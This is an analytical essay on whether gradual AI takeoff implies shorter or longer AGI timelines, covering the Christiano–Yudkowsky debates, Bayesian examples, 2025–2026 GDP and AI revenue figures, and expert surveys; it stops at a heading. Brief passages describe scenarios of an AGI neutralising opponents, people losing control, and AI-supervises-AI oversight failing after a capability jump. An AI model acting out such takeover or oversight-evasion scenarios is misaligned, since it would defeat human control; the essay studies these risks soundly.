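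The claim holds only if difficulty means the total research and compute that AGI requires. In that sense, the commenter has made AGI easier in the sudden world. Getting from the half-way system to AGI takes almost no research there, but takes years of it in the gradual world. It is like comparing a sudden AGI that needs 50 units and arrives in five years with a gradual one that needs 100 and arrives in seven. If difficulty instead means a level on a scale of ability, AGI is equally difficult in both worlds, and the commenter is right that it can arrive later in the gradual one.

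Stefan Schubert, another commenter, offered a simpler counterexample. If a sudden takeoff brought AGI tomorrow, no gradual takeoff could bring it that soon, so gradual progress would not mean a shorter timeline. Someone replied that he was comparing worlds where AGI is not equally hard to build, because people in the sudden-takeoff world already know enough to build it and people in the gradual-takeoff world don't.

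The reply is correct, but the words "every choice" are still a problem. If no research remains and no very useful AI exists yet, no gradual path is as difficult as the sudden one, so the two can't be compared. Christiano's economic test makes this gap longer than a day, since output has to go through slower doublings before it can double within a year. One commenter read the test as a limit on how quickly doublings can shorten, and estimated that a takeoff slow by that test would need at least eight more years, so one could still happen by 2030.

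The post's author faced the same problem in the opposite case. The author wrote that if every improvement is hard, a sudden takeoff cannot happen at all, so a gradual one still comes sooner than never. That makes the wording hold, but it doesn't compare two possible dates. Another commenter suggested treating Schubert's case as one where no comparison exists, and the same treatment suits this one.

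### When useful AI does not speed up research

Even at a fixed difficulty, gradual progress may not bring AGI sooner. One commenter pointed out that it won't if investment is already saturated in the sudden world, meaning that nobody could use more resources effectively. If that applies to every resource, including research labour, the pace stays at 10 units a year and AGI takes 10 years in both worlds. But more money could stop helping before more research labour does. In 2021 Christiano imagined investment so large that the supply of skilled people would be the main limit. AI that could do skilled research would ease that limit, and in the example AGI would still come in eight years.

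Revenue may also arrive too late to bring AGI sooner. A commenter noted that businesses need time to work out how to use a new system, and that a company making very fast progress may not bother to sell a model it is about to replace. If new investment begins two years after AI starts to help with research, in the example AGI arrives after seven and a half years instead of seven. If the delay is more than four years, the investment makes no difference, because AI's own research has already brought AGI by year eight.

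Yudkowsky gave a political reason to expect little revenue. He thinks regulation keeps much of the economy from using better technology. For example, researchers can design a vaccine in a day, but its makers then wait years for permission to sell it. A very capable AI might therefore earn less than its abilities suggest. Lower revenue would weaken the part of the loop that runs through investment, but a company doesn't need a regulator's approval to improve its own research tools. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* also raises the possibility that AI could earn a great deal while barely showing up in growth figures. AI revenue of just 0.1% of today's world output would be about $100 billion a year, ten times Christiano's 2021 estimate of spending on AI research.

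A more serious objection is that the money may go to the wrong research. Yudkowsky thinks AGI could come from an unusual prototype at the edge of the field while most companies invest in something else. He notes that the Wright brothers' aeroplane owed little to what everyone else was spending on travelling machines. If he is right, useful AI products could bring in trillions of dollars without completing many of the 100 units that AGI needs. Christiano doubts that such prototypes exist in a field where so many people are looking for profitable improvements. But he accepts that people might be unwilling or unable to use AI in AI research for reasons unrelated to its capabilities. If they later changed their minds, he thinks a very fast takeoff would be likely. The loop would then have its whole effect at once, without having brought AGI forward.

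The causal version of the claim still holds. If two worlds need the same total research to reach AGI, and people in both would do the same amount without AI, then AGI comes sooner in the world where earlier AI systems add to that research. Someone restated this as the claim that faster growth before takeoff means shorter timelines, which a commenter on the 2022 post thought obviously true and Schubert called almost trivial. Smooth progress alone does not bring AGI sooner, because steady progress can also be very slow. How many years gradual progress saves depends on how early AI becomes useful to researchers and how much of the remaining work it can do.

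## Why a fast takeoff suggests AGI is near, 2020 to 2026

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris used to agree with Christiano that gradual progress brings AGI sooner, because useful early systems speed up the economy. In 2020 he corrected this view, arguing that although gradual takeoffs cause shorter timelines, they are evidence for longer ones. On balance, he thought arguments for a sudden takeoff should make people expect AGI sooner.

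Shlegeris reasoned that someone who expects gradual progress can argue that AGI must be some way off, because AI can't yet do things it should manage well before AGI, such as his examples of earning a trillion dollars a year and being as competent as a bee. Someone who expects a sudden takeoff can't argue this way, since AI might do nothing so impressive until just before AGI. Shlegeris drew the two views as curves of capability over time, with a line across them at today's level. The gradual curve crosses the line early in a long climb, but the sudden curve stays low until almost the end, so AGI may be close when it crosses.

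Shlegeris thinks this is why the people he knows who think a lot about AI safety and believe in slow takeoffs also tend to believe in long timelines. One would expect the opposite from the causal argument alone.

### The inference in numbers

Bayes's rule shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds that AGI will arrive within five years ("near") and even odds that takeoff will be gradual, and treats the two questions as independent. She then observes that AI's economic impact today is modest. She gives that observation a probability of 0.1 if AGI is near and takeoff is gradual, and 0.9 in every other case. To update, she multiplies each case's starting probability by the probability of the observation in that case, then rescales the results so they add up to 100%.

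| Possibility | Starting probability | Probability of modest impact | Product | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI near, takeoff gradual | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 4% |
| AGI near, takeoff sudden | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 32% |
| AGI later, takeoff gradual | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 32% |
| AGI later, takeoff sudden | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 32% |

A committed gradualist needs only the two gradual rows. Her probability that AGI is near falls from 50% to 10%:

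0.025 / (0.025 + 0.225) = 0.1

Someone committed to a sudden takeoff still gives a 50% chance that AGI is near, because on that view modest impact is equally likely whether AGI is near or not. Someone who is sure that AGI is near uses only the first two rows and gives a gradual takeoff 10%. The forecaster who was unsure about both questions now gives 36% to AGI being near and 36% to a gradual takeoff. She began by treating the two questions as unrelated, but after observing modest impact, anything that makes her more confident that AGI is near should also make her more confident of a sudden takeoff.

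The causal argument supports the opposite conclusion. If gradual progress brings AGI sooner, a gradualist should start out thinking that AGI is more likely than not to be near. Suppose she starts at 60% and her opponent at 40%. The observation lowers her probability to 14% and leaves his at 40%. She would have to start at 90% to end up level with someone at 50%.

SDM, whose equation had shown that gradual progress brings AGI sooner, accepted the correction. The equation takes the distance to AGI as given, but forecasters know only roughly how capable AI is and how fast it is improving, not how much further it has to go. SDM suggested assuming that the sharper the jump, the lower the intelligence level at which it happens. If gradual progress still reaches AGI at level 4, sudden progress gets there first if the jump happens below a level of about 2.2. SDM thought Shlegeris was probably right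 overall, but was unsure whether anyone could weigh the two effects rigorously.

### One tension, resolved in opposite directions

Kokotajlo made a similar point in 2021, in response to the debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano. He thought everyone could agree that AGI within ten years was in tension with the kind of takeoff Christiano expected. Ten years seemed too short for the AI industry to grow so large that nobody could quickly build a much bigger system by spending more, or for world output to double over four years before AGI arrived. He reasoned that if AGI were to arrive in 2030, Christiano's view implied that output would double between 2025 and 2028 and again during 2029. Growth should then probably have been picking up in 2021, and he saw no sign of it.

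People can resolve the tension by giving up either belief. According to Kokotajlo, Cotra and Christiano mostly responded by lowering their probability of AGI within ten years, while he mostly lowered his probability of a gradual takeoff. In the example above, Cotra resembles the gradualist who ends up giving a near AGI a 10% probability, and Kokotajlo resembles the person who is sure that AGI is near and ends up giving a gradual takeoff a 10% probability. Kokotajlo added that both did some of each.

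Kokotajlo kept his timelines because he found the arguments for them more solid than the arguments about takeoff speed. He started from Cotra's model, which spreads probability over how many more orders of magnitude of compute it would take to build extremely powerful AI with the ideas of the day. He put much more probability than Christiano did on six or fewer being enough, and less on needing thirteen or more. If fewer than seven were enough, then investors were overlooking an enormous opportunity, and the AI industry was not the efficient market that Christiano's case for gradual progress relies on. Kokotajlo thought Cotra had partly reasoned in the other direction, arguing that because the market is fairly efficient, powerful AI probably can't be built with so little additional compute. In his view, the arguments about takeoff speed relied heavily on historical analogies, including his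 own, and were rarely based on models of how AI progress works.

Christiano conceded much of this in his reply. If AGI arrived within ten years, he would expect a very fast takeoff, with a median length of perhaps a year and very likely more than two months, and no time for AI to have big, broad effects first. He didn't say what he would count as the start of the takeoff. He still expected more gradual change than Yudkowsky did, and he didn't think the arguments about timelines were good enough to justify a 20% chance of AGI within ten years. He also reminded Kokotajlo that he had always given a fast takeoff a 30% chance. Kokotajlo, who had missed or forgotten this, put his own figure at 70%, or about 85% by Christiano's economic test.

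Christiano's position already includes the correlation that Shlegeris described. Suppose he gave AGI within ten years a 15% chance and thought a fast takeoff 80% likely in that case. These two figures are invented, but they fit what he said. AGI within ten years would then contribute 12 percentage points to his overall 30% probability of a fast takeoff. The other 18 points would come from the 85% chance that AGI arrives later, so a fast takeoff would be about 21% likely in that case. If he learned that AGI was less than ten years away, his probability of a fast takeoff would rise from 30% to 80% without any change in his views about how AI works.

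### The case against using GDP

These inferences depend on economic impact being a good sign of how far AI has come, which Kokotajlo had disputed in 2020. His essay criticises the use of world GDP, the total output of the world's economies, to judge either timelines or takeoff. Faster growth is an effect of AI's abilities and may come years after them. He is concerned with the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, and he thinks it could easily come before growth speeds up.

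He gives several ways this could happen. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but it could be the power behind a political faction. Governments in a cold war might keep their best systems off the market. Or companies might need several years to design products and build factories around a new AI while research continues. In that last case, people could see many profitable uses of AI and many warning signs, and growth could still jump from 3% a year to 300% without a period at 30%. This would count as a fast takeoff under Christiano's test.

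Kokotajlo also describes a scenario that shows the opposite error. A government takes over its country's main computing centres and scales up existing designs until it has AGI. The system costs $10,000 for each hour of thought and is clever enough to neutralise its opponents. It is too expensive to transform the economy at once, so economic output doubles over a four-year period before it doubles in a single year. This takeoff is slow by Christiano's test, although people lose control near the beginning.

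Kokotajlo's historical evidence is weaker. He notes that European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, while world growth didn't accelerate much until about 1850. A commenter replied that Britain's population grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, which was already fast for the time, and by 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700. Anyone looking at the right countries could therefore have seen the acceleration before 1700. Kokotajlo accepted that the case supported him less than he had thought, and that the output of the most advanced countries is a better guide than the world total. He also thought the share prices of AI companies would be a significantly better guide than world GDP.

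Others have found more problems with GDP. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* points to regulation, which Yudkowsky had argued could keep even very strong AI tools from making everybody rich. Another critic noted that output depends on the mix of goods people buy. Suppose a fixed basket of goods costs $100, and AI makes half of it ten times cheaper and leaves the rest unchanged. The basket now costs $55, so the same money buys about 1.8 times as much. If AI instead makes that half 10,000 times cheaper, the basket costs just over $50 and the same money buys about twice as much, so a thousandfold difference in what AI can do has little effect on measured output.

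All this makes modest economic impact weaker evidence. Suppose half of gradual takeoffs leave the economy almost unchanged until late, so that in those cases modest impact has a probability of 0.9 even when AGI is near. The average probability of modest impact, given a near AGI and a gradual takeoff, then rises from 0.1 to 0.5. The gradualist's probability of a near AGI falls to 36% instead of 10%, and so does the probability of a gradual takeoff for someone sure that AGI is near. One commenter argued, without giving numbers, that such evidence should move people from expecting a gradual takeoff with economic consequences to expecting a gradual takeoff without them, and that it does little to support a sudden one.

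The criticism also undercuts one of the two reasons Kokotajlo gave in 2021. If economic output is a poor guide to AI progress, the lack of time for a four-year doubling is weak evidence about whether that progress can be gradual. His other reason, that a young industry could still quickly build much bigger systems, doesn't depend on GDP.

### World output and AI revenue by late 2026

Kokotajlo's example of AGI in 2030 had output doubling between 2025 and 2028. World output grew by 3.5% in 2025, and in October 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027, according to *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth* in The Straits Times (2026). Together that makes about 10% in three years:

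1.035 × 1.031 × 1.034 ≈ 1.10

To double by the end of 2028, output would have to grow by 81% in that year alone. So if AGI arrives in 2030, it will almost certainly not follow the slow takeoff that Christiano described.

War in the Middle East has held growth down by raising energy prices, so these figures don't isolate AI's effect. But doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, and the war can't plausibly explain the gap. The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) quotes the IMF as saying that growth is "being reallocated across countries" according to their exposure to the war and to demand for AI. Forecast growth in the United States, home to several of the leading AI companies, is 2.3% for both 2026 and 2027.

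Much of AI's current contribution to economic output comes from spending on data centres and chips, which adds to output in the year it happens, whether or not the AI later does much useful work. In Business Standard's *Global economy nears limits of resilience as energy squeeze persists* (2026), the IMF says it "remains to be seen" whether the surge in demand will lead to faster productivity growth.

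American productivity figures are harder to read. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reported the view that productivity growth doubled in 2025 and that AI was entering a "harvest phase". This refers to the J-curve, the idea that a major technology does little for measured productivity, or even lowers it, while firms reorganise around it, and raises it later. If that is right, AI's early impact should be modest. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) warns that a change in productivity growth is usually obvious only in hindsight. Economists recognised the surge of the 1990s only when it was well under way.

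AI companies' revenue has grown far faster than the economy. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, took in $41 million in 2023, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports $11.56 billion for the second quarter of 2026 and $16.96 billion for the third, based on the company's filing with the US financial regulator. By the end of October, its annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, had reached about $81 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*, which cites the company's disclosures.

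The figures for OpenAI are less certain. One unnamed person put its third-quarter revenue at $10 billion, nearly 50% more than in the second quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The company declined to comment. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, has said publicly that annualised revenue was close to $50 billion at the end of September. It was still about $50 billion at the end of November, according to unnamed people cited in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

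The two companies calculate revenue differently, but their combined revenue is roughly $131 billion a year. That is about an eighth of the trillion dollars in Shlegeris's example, and 0.11% of world GDP in 2025, which Mint puts at $118 trillion. Even optimistic forecasts fall well short of a doubling of world GDP in four years. Anthropic's prospectus cites an estimate that AI's total economic impact through 2031 will be $22.5 trillion, and describes it as probably too low. That multi-year total is less than a fifth of world GDP in 2025.

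By coincidence, 0.11% is almost exactly where AI begins in the invented economy of *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, in which its part grows fivefold a year and the total barely moves until the end. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% between the second and third quarters, which would multiply it by about 4.6 if it continued for a year. Whether steady growth like this passes Christiano's test depends on its pace. One commenter, reasoning from the capital invested in AI, guessed that the dividing line lies between tripling and quadrupling each year. Simple arithmetic agrees, if everything else grows at 3%:

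- If AI's part triples each year, output starts to double within a year once AI makes up 49% of it. By then output has already grown 2.2-fold over the previous four years, so takeoff is slow.
- If AI's part quadruples each year, output starts to double within a year once AI makes up 33% of it. Over the previous four years it has grown only 1.7-fold, so takeoff is fast.

The threshold is about 3.2-fold, whatever AI's initial share. AI could therefore grow at Anthropic's recent pace, without any jump, and still fail the test for a slow takeoff. But AI is unlikely to keep up that pace until it makes up a third of the world economy. Anthropic's growth had slowed from more than 140% in the previous quarter, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, notes that the company also returned to an operating loss. Revenue is also an imperfect measure of AI's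 share of the economy, because customers may gain much more from AI than they pay for it, or less.

People disagree about whether takeoff in Christiano's sense has begun. One participant in an online discussion of the old debates thought it hadn't. World output has not gone through any of the faster doublings that Christiano predicted, so there has been little chance to find out whether takeoff will be slow. Another thought takeoff was under way, because AI systems are already better than most people in some areas and speed up work in programming and mathematics, though they are still poor at other things. Earlier writers had not expected such uneven abilities, and tended to treat takeoff as the time between AGI and superintelligence. In its filing, Anthropic claims that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, which gives some support to the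 view that takeoff is under way.

The first participant replied that Christiano mainly predicted that weaker AI would transform society first, and that the world of 2026 clearly hasn't been transformed. Anyone who thinks takeoff has started, or that AGI is only a few years away, should therefore expect what Christiano would call a fast takeoff. The participant believed neither, and so could still expect a slow takeoff later despite the ordinary economy. Someone else, though mildly surprised by how smooth AI progress had been, was willing to bet at two to one that Christiano's central predictions would prove wrong.

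## How belief in a few key insights supports both forecasts

AI's modest economic impact is compatible with AGI arriving soon only if a sudden takeoff is plausible. Many people find it plausible because they think AGI requires one or a few discoveries that nobody has made yet. If AGI is like a combination lock, which stays shut until every digit is right, then the systems that come before the last insight can do little, and takeoff is sudden. Since someone could have that insight next month, AGI could also come very soon.

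This argument makes two assumptions, and either could be true without the other. The first is that only a few insights are missing, so AGI could come very early. The second is that a system with most of the insights is still nearly useless, so takeoff would be sudden. Suppose AGI needs twenty insights and none works without the rest. Takeoff would then be sudden, but AGI would be near only if researchers already had most of the twenty. Or suppose AGI needs one more insight, but existing systems already do half the world's office work. AGI could then come next month, but takeoff would have begun years ago.

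### Secret sauce or many small steps

In the 2008 debate, Hanson expected AI to develop as industry had. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates his view with mechanical gears, which led to steam engines, which led to railways. Each invention gave people something to build on, and after some decades the world had changed, but nobody could point to the moment when industrialisation happened. On this view, AGI will be the sum of many small improvements by many people, most of them useful when they arrive, with no single missing piece.

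Yudkowsky thinks that past inventors often succeeded by finding a "secret sauce". Much of his argument with Christiano, his main opponent by 2021, was about chimpanzees. The steps from rhesus monkeys to chimps and from chimps to humans each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons. The first step changed little, but the second led to language, mathematics and nuclear weapons. That second step took about seven million of the roughly 500 million years of animal evolution. If AI's history since the 1950s followed the same proportions, AI would go from chimp level to human level in about a year, though *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* calls this comparison very forced.

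Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting chimps for science or technology, so it could have missed small changes that would have made them much better at both. AI developers do select for usefulness. Yudkowsky answered that evolution didn't select humans for building nuclear plants either, but for things like chipping flint axes and outwitting each other, and the resulting brain was general enough for physics. He accepted that progress should look at least somewhat different when developers aim for generality directly. But he saw no good reason to expect a system with most of AGI's depth and a tenth of its impact to come first.

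The chimp example is also weaker evidence for key insights than for thresholds, because the change it describes is partly in size. Bitcoin is a better example of an insight. Yudkowsky pointed out that no cryptocurrency the year before Bitcoin had used 95% of its ideas and done 10% of its trade. He also cited AlphaGo, which was suddenly much better at the board game Go than earlier programs. Christiano thought AlphaGo could jump ahead because too few people had cared about the problem to fill in the steps before it. He expected far fewer such jumps if investors put trillions of dollars into AI.

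The history of technology offers some support to both sides. AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in 38 technological trends and found ten events that clearly caused large ones. It had picked trends that might contain jumps, so ten in 38 overstates how common they are. A reader who tried to correct for this estimated a rate of 24%. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who took part in the 2021 discussions, thought the figure for AI should be much lower, perhaps 5%. Nuclear weapons relied on entirely new physics, which gave people a reason to expect a jump before any weapon was tested, and he saw nothing comparable in AI. Anyone who thinks general intelligence differs in kind from what neural networks do will disagree with him on this last point.

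Takeoff could also be sudden without a key insight. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* describes an imaginary AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 in a year leads only to a minor paper, but going from 66 to 200 transforms society, even though the rate of improvement is the same. Something like this happened on a small scale with language models. Their scores at predicting text improved fairly steadily, but nobody could have told from the scores when the models would become useful. Christiano replied that he expects gradual change in practical measures too, such as what people pay for AI, and that Yudkowsky should name a measure he thinks will jump.

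Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reaction also describes a threshold. Suppose each neutron leads on average to either 0.999 or 1.001 new ones. After 10,000 rounds, a million neutrons would become about 45 in the first case and about 22 billion in the second. If self-improving AI has a threshold like this, many small improvements could add up to crossing it. But *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* doubts that the comparison fits, because AI has no equivalent of neutrons dying out. An AI that can improve itself at all will keep improving. How fast it improves depends on whether the help it gets from each breakthrough outweighs the growing difficulty of finding the next.

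### One insight or twenty

People often treat belief in key insights as a reason to expect AGI early. A simple model shows that it mostly makes the date less certain. Suppose AGI needs one more insight, and researchers are equally likely to find it in any year, with an average wait of ten years. The probability that they find it within *t* years is:

P(within *t* years) = 1 − e^(−*t*/10)

That gives 39% within five years. The chance that the wait lasts more than twenty years is e^(−2), or 14%.

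Now suppose AGI needs twenty insights, which researchers find one at a time at an average rate of two a year. The average wait is again ten years. But AGI is very unlikely to arrive within five years, because researchers would have to find twenty insights in the time they usually take to find ten. It is also very unlikely to take more than twenty years, because they would have to find fewer than twenty in the time they usually take to find forty.

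| Insights still missing | AGI within 5 years | AGI after more than 20 years | Range containing the middle 80% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 14% | 1 to 23 years |
| 3 | 19% | 6% | 4 to 18 years |
| 20 | 0.3% | 0.02% | 7 to 13 years |

With fewer missing insights, very early and very late dates both become more likely, and the average stays the same. The median falls from 9.8 years for twenty insights to 6.9 years for one, but a few very long waits keep the average from falling too. Forecasters usually report medians, so someone who believes in a single insight may seem to expect AGI about three years sooner than someone who believes in twenty, even if their averages are the same.

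In this model, both an early and a late AGI are evidence of a sudden takeoff. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI is equally likely to need one insight or twenty. She assumes that takeoff will be sudden if there is one, and gradual if there are twenty and each is useful by itself. If AGI arrives within five years, she should be 99% sure that it needed only one insight and that takeoff will be sudden. That probability is only 32% if AGI takes between five and twenty years, but it rises above 99% if AGI takes longer than twenty. Sandberg also expected a late takeoff to be sharp, but his reason was that hardware would have accumulated in the meantime.

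A person who believes AGI needs only one insight can also keep saying that it might come at any time. If ten years pass without the insight, the average wait under the model is still ten more years. Someone who believes AGI needs twenty insights, and has seen researchers find ten of them, expects to wait five more years. This is one reason the two camps can draw such different lessons from the same decade of progress.

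But nobody knows how quickly researchers find insights of this kind, and a long wait is evidence that they find them slowly. Suppose the average wait for a single insight is either 10 years or 50, with even odds. After twenty years without success, the chance that the average is 10 years has fallen from 50% to 17%, and the expected further wait has risen from 30 years to 43. One commenter on the 2021 discussions thought Yudkowsky should have had longer timelines for this reason, since new paradigms usually take a long time to appear and this one might take centuries. The number of missing insights determines how spread out the forecast is, so a forecaster who expects AGI soon needs a separate argument that the insights will come quickly.

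### Sudden but not immediate, soon but not sudden

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain produces intelligence, expects a sudden takeoff, but not right away. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, revisits a scenario Yudkowsky popularized, in which a small team uses very little compute to build a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months. Byrnes thinks something close to this could still happen, but he expects it to come from a new, more brain-like kind of AI rather than today's large language models, which learn mainly by predicting text. In Liron and Byrnes (2025), *Interview with Steven Byrnes on Brain-like AGI, Foom & Doom*, he puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 90% and says he thinks language models will plateau.

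On this view, the wait for AGI includes the wait for a new paradigm, which could be long. If the average wait were 30 years, the single-insight model would give a 15% chance of AGI within 5 years and a 51% chance of it taking more than 20 years. Takeoff would be as sudden as it would be with a 10-year average.

A commenter made a similar case in 2022 and explained why a neglected approach could produce a jump. When most of the field works on one kind of AI, researchers quickly find the easy improvements and companies already train the largest systems they can afford, so further progress comes in small steps. But if few people are working on an approach, someone could make several important advances in a short time and then train a superhuman AGI on a university's computers. The commenter thought the approach might be able to produce a dangerous AGI a couple of years after it won most of the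 field's attention, or as soon as it did, and that a gap of ten years was implausibly long.

This case depends on language models stalling before they reach AGI. If they don't stall, the heavily funded approach gets there first, and a discovery in a neglected corner of the field comes after AGI already exists. Someone who replied to the commenter expected roughly that. They thought developers would turn language models into capable agents without a new paradigm, by refining "chain of thought", a technique in which the model writes out its reasoning step by step.

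People who expect scaling up existing methods to produce AGI within a few years can still expect a gradual takeoff, because each larger system should be somewhat more useful than the one before, and companies will sell it. Some forecasters do expect AGI to arrive soon and a long takeoff to follow.

In 2021, Kokotajlo based his short timelines on how little extra compute AGI might need, not on a missing insight, but he still thought a fast takeoff was likely. Belief in key insights can therefore lead someone to both forecasts, though a person can hold both without it.

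### Whether people hold the two beliefs together

The evidence on this is thin. Heninger (2022), in *Against a General Factor of Doom*, started from a survey in which climate experts who expected severe damage were also more opposed to geoengineering, although one might expect them to want every available remedy. He suspected that some people form a general sense of how bad things are and then answer each question to match. He thought the same might be true of AI safety researchers, and listed nine questions on which their answers seemed correlated, including how soon AGI will arrive and how abrupt takeoff will be. He said he had only a vague impression of this and no good evidence.

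Heninger looked at a few pairs of questions in AI Impacts' 2022 survey of machine learning researchers. One pair asked for the probability of human-level AI within twenty years and the probability that AI vastly smarter than people would follow within two years. Another asked for the median date for human-level AI and the probability that technological progress would be ten times faster two years later. He said the answers "didn't look correlated", but he gave no correlation coefficients and didn't say how many people had answered both questions in each pair. He also thought the survey had asked the wrong people, since his suspicion was about safety researchers.

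Kokotajlo replied, in the comments on *Against a General Factor of Doom*, that views on timelines and takeoff should be strongly correlated, and that he was surprised they weren't more so. He reasoned that the more compute it takes to train AGI, the later it arrives and the more gradually developers get there. He agreed that useful early systems have the opposite effect by speeding up research. Another commenter described a view much closer to belief in key insights, that current research will reach AGI by default, with little warning. That view explains why someone would expect AGI both soon and suddenly. The commenter didn't think it explained why the same people also tend to believe that no warning would change anyone's behaviour, so Heninger's explanation, general pessimism, may still play some part.

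Two polls after the 2021 debate covered only takeoff. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the probability of a slow takeoff by Christiano's economic test was 69%, about four points lower than before the debate. Rafael Harth asked readers to place themselves on a scale from 1 (strongly with Christiano) to 9 (strongly with Yudkowsky), and the median moved from 5 to 7. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* gives no sample size for Harth's poll. Neither poll shows whether people who moved towards Yudkowsky also expected AGI sooner.

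Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10% of those he emailed, for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Their beliefs fell into two clusters, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. Field asked when they wanted AGI, not when they expected it, and did not ask about takeoff speed. But he did find that only 27% agreed that existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI, which he defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

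Of the three groups, safety researchers seemed to think AGI was closest and were also the most confident in existing methods. This doesn't fit the idea that short timelines come from belief in a missing insight. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 3.57 on whether existing paradigms are enough, compared with 2.40 for academics and 2.29 for people in industry. They were also the least likely to agree that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, averaging 1.86 compared with 3.18 for academics and 2.93 for people in industry. However, there were only ten safety researchers, and group averages can't show which beliefs go together in one person.

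Organisers of a summit on existential risk surveyed its attendees in February 2026 and published results from 59 of them. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033, defined as AI able to automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. People with earlier dates tended to give a higher probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment, but the correlation was only −0.25, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.48 to just above zero. People with short timelines may see more risk partly because they expect a sudden takeoff, but the survey had no question about takeoff.

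*What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, comes closer to covering both timelines and takeoff. Most respondents expect AGI-like systems within a few years and superintelligence soon after, so short timelines and a fast takeoff are evidently a common combination in that group. Whether the two beliefs are correlated also depends on what the respondents who expect AGI later think about takeoff. If they expect superintelligence to follow just as quickly, there is no correlation.

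Even a clear correlation between the two forecasts wouldn't show whether people had based both on the same model of AI or on a general mood. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down arguments about AI by guests on a popular podcast, and found that disagreements over existential risk came mostly from different forecasts and different beliefs about cause and effect. This suggests that people give substantive reasons for their views, but the method covers only what speakers say, and a pessimist could have found those reasons after becoming pessimistic.

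The anonymised responses that AI Impacts has published from its 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers may allow a better test. If enough respondents answered questions about both the date of human-level AI and the speed of progress after it, anyone could calculate the correlation that Heninger tried to judge by eye.

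## Speed, continuity and the choice of milestone, 2022 to 2026

The correlation between timeline length and takeoff speed can be positive or negative depending on what counts as AGI and what counts as a fast takeoff. For years, many writers called a takeoff "slow" if it had no jumps, however little time it took. People also use "AGI" for systems that may arrive a decade apart.

### How long takeoff lasts and whether it jumps

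Suppose takeoff starts with AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and ends with AI that can do all of them. Here are four invented histories:

| Takeoff | Length | Share of tasks AI can do halfway through | Largest gain in one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow and gradual | 10 years | 60% | under 1 percentage point |
| Fast and gradual | 1 year | 60% | about 7 points |
| Slow and sudden | 10 years | 25% | 70 points |
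| Fast and sudden | 1 year | 25% | 70 points |

In both sudden histories, AI creeps from 20% to 30% and then jumps to 100%.

*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, a 2020 post, distinguishes sudden progress from fast progress. Guns are an example of slow, gradual progress. The 15th-century arquebus did more damage than a crossbow and was easier to use, but it fired more slowly and was much less accurate. Muskets and rifles were each somewhat better than earlier guns. Powered flight arrived suddenly because there are few intermediate steps between a glider and an aeroplane, and so few people were working on the problem that the Wright brothers could make several breakthroughs in a row. But flying took decades more to become an ordinary way to cross an ocean. AI would follow a similar path if one insight produced AGI almost overnight but superintelligence then had to wait ten years for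 new chip factories.

Yudkowsky's scenario of an AI that improves itself from unimpressive to superintelligent within days is both fast and sudden. Cotra and Piper describe a fast but gradual takeoff in *Continuous doesn't mean slow*. They estimate that a company whose AI can fully replace its employees could multiply its workforce 100,000-fold and might have vastly superhuman systems in under a year. Each month's system could still be only somewhat better than the last.

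The people in this debate also don't divide neatly into fast and slow. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, which describes a 2021 model of AI risk, summarises the views of three of them. Yudkowsky expects AI to improve itself explosively and also expects a separate jump around human level. Christiano expects the explosion without the jump. Hanson expects neither, but he thinks the economy could end up doubling every few weeks or months, which is still fast by most standards. None of the three expects a jump without an explosion.

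The same post defines a jump as a very large and sudden gain that goes well beyond what the earlier trend would suggest. By that standard, an AI that has gained seven percentage points every month can gain seven more without a jump. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, similarly treats continuity as a matter of surprise and speed as a separate question. But it then associates slow takeoff with linear or exponential growth, and fast takeoff with growth whose rate keeps rising. The shape of a curve doesn't determine how long it takes to climb. An ability that doubles every week grows exponentially and is about 1,000 times greater after ten weeks. Now take an ability that grows at an ever-increasing rate, with *t* in years:

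ability = 1 / (1 − *t*/10)

It takes 9.99 years to become 1,000 times greater.

Length and jumps also matter for different reasons. Length matters most to a government that needs two years to pass a law. *takes on takeoff* lists reasons to worry about jumps: safety techniques that worked before a jump may fail after it, and having each AI supervise the next works only if the next is just slightly smarter. That method could fail in a ten-year takeoff with one large jump, even though lawmakers would have plenty of time.

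### Attempts to fix the terms

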